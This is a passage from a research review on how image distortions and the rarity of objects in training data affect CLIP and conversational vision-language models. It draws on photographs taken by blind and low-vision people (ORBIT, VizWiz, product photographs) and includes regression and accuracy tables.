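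Cropping leaves the remaining pixels untouched, so the harm depends on which part is missing. Losing half of a plain mug may not matter, but losing the only corner of a packet that shows the flavor does. In an example from BRUCE, a model asked to compare the acidity of four molecules answered correctly with 60% of the picture removed. It answered wrongly with 80% removed, when parts of the molecules were missing and even a chemist could hardly have answered.

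Rotating an image keeps nearly all its detail but still causes errors, because an image encoder has no built-in rule that a sideways mug is still a mug. The encoder learns which patterns appear in the patches of a picture and where. Most photographs are upright, so rotation puts patterns in places where they rarely appeared during training. Saxena and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for warping, which breaks up the patterns inside the patches, while a change in brightness leaves their layout intact. They did not test this explanation directly.

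Rotation had a mild effect in their tests. Turning a picture by up to 30 degrees was not among the five most harmful distortions for any model on MMBench. Flipping it upside down was much worse, lowering scores by an average of 10.3 points, more than 39 of the 42 strong distortions did. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because the answer key stays the same even when a mirror flip swaps left and right or an upside-down flip swaps above and below.

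Both studies test only rotations of less than 45 degrees, while Garg and colleagues count a product as rotated only beyond 45 degrees. The studies therefore leave out the rotations that matter most for product photographs. A small drop in performance at 20 or 30 degrees does not show that models can read a box lying on its side.

### How distortion draws CLIP's embeddings together

Bao and colleagues measured two kinds of variance in CLIP's image embeddings to find out why distortion makes it confuse objects. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The variance between classes is the average squared distance from each class's mean embedding to the overall mean. The variance within classes is the average squared distance from each picture's embedding to the mean of its own class. Both shrank as the distortions grew stronger, meaning that the embeddings became more alike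 both between and within classes.

Across clean images and 75 combinations of distortion and strength, accuracy correlated at 0.98 with the variance between classes and at 0.86 with the variance within classes.

Bao and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a simplified model of two classes. Each embedding combines features that identify the class, with total strength $a$, and irrelevant features such as the background, with strength $b$. A distortion of severity $s$ adds a pattern shared by all the distorted pictures, with strength $c$, and random noise with strength $n$. CLIP scales every embedding to the same length, so anything the distortion adds leaves less room for the rest. In this notation, their result is

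$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac{a}{a+b+s^2(c+n)},\qquad V_{\text{within}}=\frac{b+s^2n}{a+b+s^2(c+n)}.$$

Suppose $a=b=4$, $c=3$ and $n=1$. As the severity rises from 0 to 1 to 2, the variance between classes falls from 0.50 to 0.33 to 0.17, while the variance within classes falls only from 0.50 to 0.42 to 0.33. The classes move together faster than the pictures within each class do, so the classes overlap more and CLIP makes more mistakes.

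The high correlation does not prove that the shrinkage causes the errors, but Bao and colleagues also tried to reverse the shrinkage. They adjusted a small set of the encoder's parameters to push apart the groups of pictures that CLIP had assigned to different classes, without using the correct labels. On ImageNet-C, average accuracy rose from 39.6% to 47.0%. Their method also moves the embeddings of the class names toward the pictures, so the wider spacing may not account for the whole gain.

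Distortion pulls all the classes closer together, including those the model has learned well, whereas a shortage of guide canes in the training data should mainly affect guide canes and the objects they resemble.

### Lost information and unused information

To check whether a distorted picture still shows enough to identify the object, researchers can test whether a person or another model can name it.

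*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested both people and models on six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. In a laboratory, 19 people saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and sorted it into one of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair. On pictures broken into vertical lines at the highest strength, people did better than every model tested, so the pictures still held enough information for a person, and the models failed to use it. On three other distortions, including the geometric shapes, the best model was far more accurate than the best person. Low human accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone.

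Li and colleagues then trained a large CLIP-based classifier on more than 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with image patches. Most of the distorted pictures must have contained enough information to identify the class, or training could not have helped so much. The researchers suspect that the trained model used cues that people would not. The classes were also very broad, and a distorted picture can still show that an object is a bottle when the words naming its contents are unreadable.

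When Bao and colleagues adapted CLIP to elastic warping, its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 43.9%, so the warped pictures contained information that the original model had not used. In Erol's experiment, the two models made six errors on blurred pictures, and in each case the other model answered correctly. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, but the blur had probably not made all six pictures unreadable.

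### Distorted pictures may also be rare in training

The two kinds of error may have more in common than the experiments suggest. If a model fails on upside-down mugs because it was trained on few upside-down pictures, that failure also comes from a shortage of training data. *BATCLIP* similarly suggests that CLIP loses accuracy on distorted images because its original training did not prepare it for them. The large gains that Li and colleagues got from training on distorted pictures are consistent with this explanation.

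The explanation works less well for blur and compression, which are common on the web. Li and colleagues easily found pictures in LAION-400M that resembled the ImageNet-C distortions. On a standard measure of distance between sets of images, ImageNet-C was about 40 units from LAION and their own artificial test was about 70, so ImageNet-C is closer to what these models were trained on. But they did not count the blurred pictures or grade them by strength. Severe blur may be rare even if slight blur is common, and that shortage could still explain CLIP's low scores on the most strongly distorted images.

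The results for conversational models partly fit this pattern. JPEG compression is very common online, and even the strongest setting in VLM-RobustBench lowered the scores of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 by less than a point. Warped and upside-down photographs are presumably much rarer, and they caused some of the largest drops. Nobody has counted them, though, and compression may remove less of the information a model uses.

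Including some distorted pictures in the training data does not guarantee good results. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) trained a small image classifier with noise added to 10% of its pictures, or roughly 130 noisy examples per ImageNet class. The classifier scored 43.0% on noisy test pictures and about 55% on clean ones. The paper did not train a version without noise, so how much the noisy examples helped is unknown. *RobustCLEVR* (2023) made that comparison for models that divide a computer-generated scene into separate objects. Models trained with each type of distortion applied to 1% of the pictures were generally less robust than models trained only on clean pictures. Neither experiment used a VLM.

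If the objection is right, distortion errors occur because the training data has too few viewing conditions rather than too few objects. Training on blurred photographs of other things might help a model recognize a blurred cereal box, but training on additional clear photographs of the box would not. It is uncertain how much training on one condition helps with others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types.

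Some distortion errors would remain even with unlimited training data, because a model can only guess at words outside the frame. Standard training for image classifiers already includes randomly cropped pictures, so a lack of cropped training examples probably doesn't fully explain errors on cropped photographs.

### Whether distortion hurts rare objects more

No published experiment seems to have tested a VLM on both rare and common objects with the same distortions, at several strengths, applied to both. The closest result is from *Worldwide LiveVQA*, which tested models on rotated and flipped pictures of newly learned material but had no matching set of familiar objects.

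Distortion may overturn a larger share of right answers for rare objects, because the correct name may score only slightly higher than the next-best one. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a mug a similarity of 0.30 for "mug" and 0.20 for the next-best name, and gives a photograph of a guide cane 0.26 for "guide cane" and 0.25 for "walking stick". A distortion that narrowed each gap by 0.02 would make only the second answer wrong. However, a model that already misidentifies most guide canes in clean pictures has little accuracy to lose, so the drop in percentage points could be smaller for rare objects even if distortion overturned a larger share of the right answers.

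A researcher could test, mostly with existing data, whether distortion lowers a model's accuracy more for rare classes. ImageNet-C has distorted pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and two of the groups that counted concepts in LAION-400M's captions included those classes. The researcher could run a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M on the original and distorted pictures, then check whether accuracy drops more for classes with low counts.

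Such a test would need many classes, because some lose more accuracy under distortion for reasons unrelated to frequency. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports results for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures in each of its ten classes. Average accuracy fell from 93.7% on clean pictures to 79.8% when they were out of focus and 41.6% with Gaussian noise, but the losses varied by class. Dogs were the most vulnerable class under frost and pixelation. Under noise, the classifier labeled many pictures of other things as frogs. If a test compared only one rare object with one common object, researchers could easily mistake differences like these for an effect of rarity. The test would also have to account for close look-alikes, which are more common among the rare classes, because telling them apart depends on the fine detail that blur removes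 first.

### How artificial distortions differ from real photographs

A program usually applies one distortion at a time, evenly across an otherwise good picture. A photograph taken by a person may be dark, tilted and blurred at once, and two faults together may do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. The faults also vary within the picture. When a camera focuses on the wall behind a soup can, the can is blurred and the wall is sharp, while a program blurs both.

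Rotating or cropping an image with a program also differs from what happens in real photographs. A program rotates the whole scene, including the table and the room. In a real photograph, a box may lie on its side on a level table, so only the box looks unusual. If someone turns the box around, the camera records a different side, and no program can produce that view from a picture of the front. Poor framing often happens because the camera is too close, which cuts off part of the object but makes the rest larger and easier to read. Cropping a finished picture also cuts off part of the object, but it adds no detail to the rest.

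The distortion strengths are also somewhat arbitrary. Saxena and colleagues set their own levels instead of using those of ImageNet-C, so "strong" does not mean the same thing in the two tests. Neither scale is based on how often people take pictures that bad. For someone whose photographs are often slightly blurred but never warped, a small drop in accuracy under mild blur could matter more than a 25-point drop under strong warping.

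Real photographs lack the main advantage of these experiments, because a blurred photograph taken by a blind person has no otherwise identical sharp version. So researchers have to compare separate photographs, in which the object, the background and the fault may all differ at once.

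## Photographs by blind people: separating rare objects from poor images in CLIP

Massiceti and colleagues tested 25 CLIP models on photographs by blind and low-vision people and used statistics to separate the effect of the object from that of image quality. The models' image encoders ranged from the small ViT-B/32 to the large ViT-g/14, and their training datasets contained between 1.4 million and 3.8 billion image-text pairs.

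### Two collections of photographs

ORBIT is a collection of 3,822 phone videos of 486 objects, filmed by 77 blind and low-vision people. Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) built it to develop apps that people can teach to recognize their own belongings. The participants chose the objects and typed the names themselves, so the labels include "my braille displat" and "p939411 white cane". "Clean" videos show an object alone on a clear surface, and "clutter" videos show it among other things. For a clean video, participants put one hand beside the object, held the phone as close to it as possible, then slowly drew the phone back toward their body. They repeated this for other sides of the object.

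The other collection, VizWiz-Classification, comes from photographs that blind people took to find out what something was. In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Bafghi and Gurari (2023) selected 8,900 of these photographs and labeled them with 200 ImageNet categories, none of which is an object made for blind people. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) provides the labels for blur, rotation and other faults. A photograph counts as having a fault if at least two of five crowd workers reported it.

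Bafghi and Gurari considered a photograph only if at least two of its five captions named one of their categories. This left out most pictures in which people couldn't identify the object, so errors on the rest are mostly failures of the model. The two researchers tested 100 image classifiers and found that accuracy was about 10 points lower on photographs with faults than on those without. A classifier that scored one point higher on ImageNet-C, the test with artificial distortions, tended to score only 0.56 points higher on the faulty photographs.

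Massiceti and colleagues tested CLIP models on photographs by blind people, from ORBIT and VizWiz-Classification, and on web photographs from MS-COCO and Open Images, using tests of the same size and format. Accuracy was 15 points lower on average on the photographs by blind people, with gaps ranging from 6.7 to 22.8 points across models. This comparison can't show the cause, because the collections differ in both objects and image quality. MS-COCO, for example, covers only 80 common kinds of object.

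### Accuracy on objects made for blind people

To isolate the effect of the object, three annotators sorted ORBIT's objects into 55 disability objects, which assist blind people, and 431 ordinary ones. They marked 42 of the disability objects, such as guide canes, as used only by blind people. Sighted people also use the rest, such as dog leads.

CLIP then had to choose among 20 names for each picture: the correct name and those of 19 ordinary objects of different kinds. Random guessing would give 5% accuracy. The researchers ran five such tests for each disability object and paired each test with one on an ordinary object. The table shows the 25 models' average accuracy in percent.

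| Kind of object | Clean frames | Cluttered frames |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.9 | 50.9 |
| Disability | 41.8 | 25.8 |
| Used only by blind people | 36.5 | 22.6 |

In clean frames, the gap between ordinary and disability objects is 17.1 points, and it is 22.4 points for objects used only by blind people. (The paper's text gives 21.1 and 25.3, which appear to be averages over clean and cluttered frames.)

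Clutter lowered accuracy by 8 points on ordinary objects and by 16 on disability objects, possibly because the other things in the scene were mostly ordinary. If a guide cane lay next to a mug and "mug" was on the list, CLIP could match the picture to "mug". Qu and Xie's pasted images caused a similar problem.

Image generators provide a check that doesn't involve photographs by blind people. Massiceti and colleagues asked DALL-E 2, which relies on CLIP embeddings, to draw ten disability objects and ten ordinary ones. It drew the correct object in 18 of 80 pictures for disability objects and 74 of 80 for ordinary ones. For "guide cane", it drew walking sticks. Blur and bad framing can't explain these errors, because the model received only text. However, the researchers had picked the five best- and five worst-recognized objects of each kind, so the exact proportions would not hold for a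 random selection.

### How often captions mention these objects

In a talk on the study, Massiceti attributed the gaps to the scarcity of disability content in training data. To measure this scarcity, the researchers searched the captions of three public datasets (LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B) for phrases that name physical objects. They then listed several names for each kind of object in ORBIT and counted the phrases that contained each name. Per name searched, disability objects had 16 to 17 times fewer mentions than ordinary ones.

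Disability objects varied widely around that average. Massiceti and colleagues' supplementary tables list 18,326 mentions of disability objects in LAION-400M, of which 17,620 were for glasses. The search terms for glasses included "glass" and "frame", and partial matches counted, so "wine glass" and "picture frame" would both have been included. The other 12 kinds of disability object had 706 mentions in total. Talking-book players had none, and liquid level sensors, which beep when a cup is nearly full, had one.

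Dividing by the number of names also affects the ratio, since most disability objects had five or more names and each ordinary object had two. Comparing medians avoids both problems. The median disability object, the guide cane, has 21 mentions and the median ordinary object has about 1,190, so by this measure a typical disability object is about 57 times rarer.

The absolute counts are probably not totals. They include only 87,366 mentions of the color black in LAION-400M, about 0.02% of the phrases, whereas the study of what captions leave out found "black" in 3.2% of LAION captions. The researchers may have counted each distinct phrase once, however many captions contained it. In that case, 21 distinct phrases mention guide canes and 10,360 mention mugs. The ratio of training examples could be larger or smaller than the ratio of phrases.

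### Why a larger dataset leaves the gap in place

Massiceti and colleagues found that CLIP models with more training data were more accurate on both kinds of object, but the gap between them stayed about the same. The log-linear trend predicts this. If an ordinary object appears $f_o$ times in the training data and a disability object $f_d$ times, the predicted gap is

$$\big(a+b\log_{10}f_o\big)-\big(a+b\log_{10}f_d\big)=b\log_{10}\frac{f_o}{f_d}.$$

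If a dataset grows $k$-fold with the same mix of objects, both counts grow $k$-fold. Their ratio, $(kf_o)/(kf_d)$, still equals $f_o/f_d$, so the gap doesn't change. Web datasets come close to keeping the same mix as they grow. From LAION-400M to LAION-2B, mentions of guide canes rose from 21 to 79 and mentions of mugs from 10,360 to 39,145, both about 3.8-fold.

The measured gaps fit the formula only roughly. On clean frames, the gap averaged 15.7 points for models trained on fewer than 100 million pairs, 20.7 for those trained on 100 million to 1 billion, and 14.5 for those trained on more. The gap doesn't rise or fall steadily with the amount of training data, but the groups also differ in model size and in how the developers filtered the data. The first group includes models that recognized few objects of any kind, which limits how large its average gap could be. The formula must also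 fail eventually, because accuracy on ordinary objects can't exceed 100%. Parashar and colleagues found that the gap between rare and common ImageNet classes did shrink somewhat from LAION-400M to LAION-2B.

As an illustration, suppose that frequency explains the whole gap of 17.1 points and that ordinary objects are 17 times as common. The logarithm of 17 is 1.23, so

$$b=\frac{17.1}{1.23}\approx13.9$$

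points for each tenfold increase. That is more than twice the slope of about 6.1 calculated earlier from Udandarao and colleagues' results for a small LAION-400M model. With a slope of 6.1, a 17-fold difference would produce a gap of only 7.5 points. A 57-fold difference would produce 10.7. Slopes from different tests aren't strictly comparable, and here CLIP chose among only 20 names. Still, the mismatch suggests that something besides frequency adds to the gap, or that the true difference in frequency is larger than the caption counts indicate.

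Massiceti and colleagues also changed the descriptions while keeping the objects the same. They described each object by either its color, as in "yellow mug", or its material, as in "plastic cup". This matters in practice because blind people often describe things by how they feel. CLIP was 7.1 points less accurate when the descriptions used materials, which the captions mention about a quarter as often as colors. The difficulty of the objects can't explain this difference, since the objects were the same. But many household objects are plastic, so color may distinguish them better than material does.

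### Measuring faults and objects together

The researchers used logistic regression to separate the effect of each fault from that of the object. This method estimates how the probability $p$ of a right answer depends on several things at once. In simplified notation, their equation is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_1+\beta_1X+\alpha_2D+\beta_2DX.$$

$X$ is 1 if the picture has a certain fault and 0 otherwise. $D$ is 1 if the object is one that only blind people use. The interaction term $DX$ is therefore 1 only when such an object appears in a picture with the fault, and its coefficient is $\beta_2$. The full equation has a separate $X$ for blur, viewpoint (an object turned from its usual position), occlusion, lighting and framing, so it can estimate the effect of blur while holding the other four constant.

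The coefficients are hard to read because they apply to the logarithm of the odds. The researchers therefore converted them to average changes in probability, in percentage points. Their own example is occlusion. Averaged over the 25 models, accuracy was 29 points lower for objects used only by blind people, and occlusion cost 9 points. The interaction term was +2. For a guide cane partly covered by a hand, the three figures add up to

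$$-29-9+2=-36$$

points compared with an ordinary object in a picture without faults. Since 29 of those points come from the object itself, occlusion accounts for the other 7. It therefore did slightly less harm to disability objects than to ordinary ones.

The next table gives the effects of all five faults in clean ORBIT frames, in percentage points. The averages come from individual models' results in the study's supplement. The "largest models" are the eight with ViT-L/14, ViT-H/14 or ViT-g/14 image encoders.

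| Fault | Effect on ordinary objects | Interaction, all 25 models | Interaction, eight largest models | Disability frames with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | −11 | 0 | −4 | 2,237 |
| Viewpoint | −9 | +14 | +11 | 394 |
| Occlusion | −9 | +2 | 0 | 976 |
| Lighting | −23 | −16 | −20 | 205 |
| Poor framing | +4 | +6 | +12 | 3,290 |

Massiceti and colleagues conclude that image faults typically reduce CLIP's accuracy no more for disability objects than for ordinary ones, with overexposure the only exception. But their regression on ORBIT combined overexposed and underexposed pictures because there were few of each, so the exception applies to bad lighting in general.

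Poor framing had a positive effect because of how the participants filmed. At the start of each clean video, the phone was so close that part of the object was outside the picture, but the rest appeared large and detailed. As the phone moved back, the framing improved and the object looked smaller. The regression controlled for the other faults, but not for the size of the object in the picture.

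In VizWiz-Classification, where people did not film this way, poor framing lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 1 point on average. Rotation lowered it by 8 points and occlusion by 14, although only 142 photographs had occlusion. The reported 8-point drop for lighting appears to be the sum of 3 points for overexposure and 5 for underexposure. Blur lowered accuracy by only 1 point, compared with 11 in ORBIT. One likely reason is that Bafghi and Gurari's selection removed photographs so blurred that few people could name the object.

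Bafghi and Gurari's classifiers scored about 6 points lower on blurred photographs than on photographs without faults, and about 7.5 points lower on badly framed ones. But badly framed photographs are often rotated or blurred as well, so a direct comparison like this one mixes the effects of different faults. The regression helps separate them. The results may also differ from CLIP's partly because these classifiers had learned only from labeled images.

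### How far the interaction result holds

The averages in the table include some very weak models. The occlusion interaction ranged from −15 to +31 points across models, and its average is positive only because of four small ViT-B/32 models, each trained on 128 million pairs or fewer. Without them, the average is about −1. For the eight largest models it is close to zero, so occlusion seems to harm both kinds of object about equally.

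Blur is different because its interaction was negative in all eight of the largest models and statistically significant in six. In these models, blur lowered accuracy by about 12 points on ordinary objects and about 15 or 16 on disability objects. App developers are more likely to choose the larger models, so this result probably matters more than the average of zero. It also fits the idea that a model scores a weakly learned name only slightly above the alternatives, so a modest distortion can change its answer.

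The viewpoint result is questionable. The main effect of −9 and the interaction of +14 add up to +5, which would mean that CLIP recognizes disability objects better when they are turned from their usual position. Only 394 frames of these objects had the fault, about 5% of the total, and they may come from a few objects that CLIP happened to recognize well.

The 205 badly lit frames raise the same concern. ORBIT's videos have 30 frames per second, and neighboring frames are nearly identical, so those frames could come from just a few videos. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but the regression still treats errors on different frames as unrelated, so its results are probably less statistically significant than reported.

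Adding up the effects in percentage points is also only an approximation. If CLIP correctly named 65% of ordinary objects in pictures without faults, its expected accuracy on a badly lit disability object would be 65 − 29 − 23 − 16, or −3%. The regression itself can't produce a negative probability. A coefficient $\beta$ changes the probability by about $\beta\,p(1-p)$, which shrinks as $p$ approaches 0. The researchers averaged this quantity over all the frames, so the average can be quite wrong for objects that CLIP rarely recognizes.

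Whether faults harm disability objects more or less also depends on the scale. With the same invented starting point of 65%, the occlusion example gives these figures:

| Object | Accuracy without occlusion (%) | Accuracy with occlusion (%) | Drop in points | Cut in the odds (%) | Right answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 56 | 9 | 31 | 14 |
| Used only by blind people | 36 | 29 | 7 | 27 | 19 |

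Occlusion lowers accuracy less for the disability object than for the ordinary one, whether the drop is measured in percentage points or in odds. But it removes 19% of the right answers for the disability object and only 14% for the ordinary one, so the smaller drop in points doesn't mean that CLIP is better at recognizing the disability object when it is partly hidden. For someone who relies on the app to find a cane, the best measure is probably the final accuracy of 29%.

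### Differences other than rarity

Disability objects differ from ordinary ones in appearance as well as frequency. Canes are long and thin, and a Braille display looks much like a keyboard. The 42 objects used only by blind people fall into nine kinds, such as canes, magnifiers and Braille devices, so a few kinds that are hard to recognize for reasons other than rarity could strongly affect the average.

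Names are another difference. The Victor Reader Stream is a talking-book player, but its name doesn't make that clear, and DALL-E 2 drew books and river streams for it. To test the effect of names, Massiceti and colleagues replaced them with descriptions written by GPT-4, using two published methods. On clean frames, accuracy on disability objects rose from 41.8% to 48.3% with one method and 50.1% with the other. Accuracy on ordinary objects fell slightly, to 57.0% with both. With the same pictures and models, the gap therefore shrank from 17.1 points to 8.7 and 6.9.

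CLIP's image encoder must therefore capture more about these objects than its accuracy with their names suggests, and a small test with example pictures supports this. The improvement from using descriptions is consistent with the rare-object explanation, because a description replaces a rare phrase with common words. But a description would also help when a brand name is misleading, no matter how often that name appeared in training.

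The ranking of individual disability objects gives little support to the idea that CLIP recognizes objects better when captions mention them more often. White canes and a folded guide cane are among the five objects CLIP recognized best, while a dictaphone is among the five worst, even though captions mention dictaphones about twice as often. A Braille device labeled "my braille displat" is in the top five and another labeled "braille note" is in the bottom five, but captions mention Braille devices only four times in total. Some scatter is likely with so few objects and such small counts, and Wen and colleagues found similar scatter among rare ImageNet classes.

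ORBIT would also allow a better comparison. About a fifth of its ordinary object types, including watering cans, measuring spoons and phone stands, are mentioned in LAION-400M no more often than guide canes. If rarity causes the gap, CLIP should do about as badly on these as on disability objects with similar counts. If it recognizes them much better, something else about disability objects, such as their names or shapes, must explain part of the gap. Massiceti and colleagues did not report this comparison.

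### Assistive objects in newer models

Later work suggests that other models have the same gap. *A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (2024) lists 90 kinds of objects that matter to blind people on roads and sidewalks. In a preliminary test of seven vision models, most failures came from the models' lack of knowledge of these objects. This is weaker evidence about rarity, because the models were of several types, and a detector with a fixed list of classes can't name anything outside that list.

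*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) tested seven conversational VLMs released in 2024 on 1,036 ORBIT videos, asking each model what the object was. Scores ranged from 52.2% to 69.8% on everyday objects and from 20.8% to 44.2% on assistive objects, with a gap of at least 20 points for every model. Qwen2-VL, which did best on everyday objects, scored only 39.7% on assistive ones.

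These figures can't be compared directly with CLIP's. The models answered in free text, and another language model rated each answer on a three-point scale, so partly right answers received some credit. The questions also contained hints. For example, one model was asked what type of "assistive measuring device" appeared in a video of a liquid level indicator, and it answered "measuring cup", a common object with a related use. DALL-E 2 made a similar error when it drew a walking stick instead of a guide cane.

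Karamolegkou and colleagues link the gap to the rarity of assistive objects in training data, but they did not count how often these objects appeared in that data. They found no evidence that any of the models had trained on ORBIT. A video shows an object from several distances and angles, so one bad frame is less likely to cause an error than one bad photograph. But a whole video can be dark or blurred, and the researchers did not report separate scores for such videos.

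## Product photographs: familiar goods that models miss when the image is poor

Objects made for blind people are rare in training data, so a model may miss them even in a good photograph. Many groceries and household goods are common, so photographs of them can test whether a model misses familiar objects when the image is poor. Garg and colleagues assembled 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people, 729 good and 1,130 poor, and had four conversational VLMs caption each one. The models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B, all released in 2024 or 2025.

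### How the researchers chose and marked the photographs

The photographs come from VizWiz, where five crowd workers had captioned each picture and reported its faults. Garg and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least three workers could caption it and workers had found text in it. For the good set, at least four workers had to report no fault, and the researchers then removed any picture with even mild distortion. For the poor set, at least four workers had to agree on a fault. The study therefore compares very good pictures with clearly faulty ones and leaves out those of medium quality.

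Four researchers then recorded the product, brand and variety in each picture (for example, candy, Lemonhead & Friends, chewy). They could search online for pictures of the product, and they dropped any photograph whose contents they could not confirm. This step reduced the poor set from 1,696 photographs to 1,130. A sighted person could identify the product in every remaining picture, though sometimes with the help of an online search, which the models did not have.

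The same team checked all 7,436 captions by hand, without knowing which model had written a caption or which faults the workers had reported. A caption had to give the product, brand and variety and contain no serious error, so "Mucinex expectorant" was wrong if the box also said "maximum strength". This standard reflects what users need, since the most frequent error in the researchers' survey of 86 blind and low-vision people was an accurate caption that left out critical information. But the accuracy figures therefore count omissions together with misidentifications, and Garg and colleagues do not report how many there were of each.

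### Accuracy by fault

The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| All poor | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Poor framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
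| Blur and poor framing | 242 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |
| Poor framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| All three | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |

The other 87 poor photographs had faults such as bad lighting or obstruction, alone or in combination.

Accuracy fell by 24 points for GPT-4.1 and by 51 for Molmo. When a photograph's only fault was rotation, GPT-4.1 still named 89% of the products, but Molmo named 35%. There were only 55 such photographs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The artificial rotation tests found little harm, but these products lay at steeper angles than the pictures in those tests.

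Users' impressions match GPT-4.1's results better than Molmo's. The survey respondents rated framing and blur as the most harmful to captions and rotation as the least harmful, although 15 of the 86 were unsure about rotation. Respondents also complained about labels on cans and bottles, but rounded labels made little difference in the test. On good photographs, GPT-4.1 scored 98.8% on products with a rounded label and 98.3% on products with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text.

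### From odds to probabilities

Garg and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each fault while holding the others constant. They counted blur or poor framing as present if at least two workers had reported it. For GPT-4.1, an upright product and a package with no rounded label or text panel, their equation reduces to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=3.64-2.14B-1.86F+1.19BF,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct caption, $B$ is 1 if the picture is blurred and $F$ is 1 if it is badly framed. With neither fault, the odds are $e^{3.64}$, or about 38 to 1, and the probability is 38/39, or 97%. The other cases follow in the same way.

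| Faults | Log-odds | Odds of a correct caption | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 38 to 1 | 97 |
| Poor framing | 1.78 | 5.9 to 1 | 86 |
| Blur | 1.50 | 4.5 to 1 | 82 |
| Blur and poor framing | 0.83 | 2.3 to 1 | 70 |

The paper reports its results as changes in odds, which are easy to misread. Blur cuts GPT-4.1's odds of a correct caption by 88%, but its accuracy by only about 16 points. In the same regression, blur cuts Llama's odds slightly less, by 85%, yet its accuracy drops from 87% to 49%. Llama loses more than twice as many points because it starts much closer to even odds.

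### Why a second fault adds less harm

The positive interaction term, 1.19, means that poor framing lowers the odds of a correct answer less when the picture is already blurred. Poor framing cuts GPT-4.1's odds by 84% in a sharp picture and by 49% in a blurred one. Without the interaction term, the equation would predict 41% accuracy for pictures with both faults, instead of 70%.

In percentage points, however, this regression shows almost no difference. Poor framing lowers GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 12 points with or without blur. That result depends partly on the regression's assumption that the interaction is the same for all four models. When Garg and colleagues also fitted a separate regression for each model, the second fault did less harm on both scales. Poor framing lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 15 points in a sharp picture and 9 in a blurred one, and Llama's by 32 and 13.

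One likely reason is that the two faults often destroy the same information. If blur has made the words "light red" unreadable on a can of kidney beans, cropping them out changes nothing. Products that a model can still identify despite blur also tend to have large lettering or a distinctive design, which helps when part of the package is out of frame.

The selection of photographs may also contribute. The researchers had to drop pictures they couldn't identify, which probably removed a larger share of those with several faults and left the easier ones. Garg and colleagues suggest instead that models fail once a picture is bad enough, whatever else is wrong with it. This explanation fits Molmo better than GPT-4.1, since Molmo was right on 16% of pictures with all three faults and GPT-4.1 was right on 64%.

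The regression also records only whether a fault is present, so it treats slight and severe blur alike. It counts the four captions of each photograph as separate observations, so its results are probably less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

### The argument against missing knowledge

Garg and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' finding that models fail on objects with few training examples, but doubt that it explains these errors. If the models had not learned the products, they should have failed on the good photographs too, but GPT-4.1 failed on only 11 of those 729 and Gemini on 31. The models also missed brands that must be common in web data, such as Sprite and Tide. In the photograph of Tide Pods, the edge of the picture cuts off parts of both words. GPT-4.1 and Gemini gave the full name, Llama gave only the brand, and Molmo identified the product only as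 laundry detergent.

The evidence that poor image quality, rather than missing knowledge, causes the failures is stronger for GPT-4.1 than for Llama and Molmo. GPT-4.1 failed on 1.5% of the good photographs. Even if all those failures came from missing knowledge, unknown products would have to be about 17 times as common in the poor set to explain its 25% failure rate there. That is unlikely, since both sets come from the same collection. Llama and Molmo failed on 13–14% of the good photographs. If the same share of products in the poor set were unknown to them, missing knowledge could account for up to a quarter of Llama's failures there and a fifth of Molmo's.

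The good and poor photographs show different products, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Crinkled or shiny packets may be harder both to photograph and to read. But the researchers could confirm a half-visible product more easily if it was well known, so the poor set may contain a higher proportion of famous brands. If so, the models did badly on the poor set even though its products were more familiar.

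Two pairs of photographs come closer to a controlled comparison. All four models recognized Honey Nut Cheerios in one picture. In another, which cut off more of the name, Llama called the cereal Heinz baked beans and Molmo called it Froot Loops, even though the bee mascot was visible in both pictures. The other pair shows packages of Mucinex, blurred and turned 90 degrees. When half of the "M" was outside the frame, no model gave a fully correct caption, and Llama and Molmo read the name as "Aucinex". Three of the four gave fully correct captions when the whole letter was visible. Missing knowledge of the product can't explain these changes, but two pairs are too few to show how often they occur.

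In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison systematically, testing four open models on pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. A model counted as recognizing a subject if it answered yes to the right name and no to three wrong names of the same type. The researchers then increased the blur, noise and compression and lowered the resolution until the model no longer passed. Since the subject and the model's training stayed the same, the image must have caused the failure.

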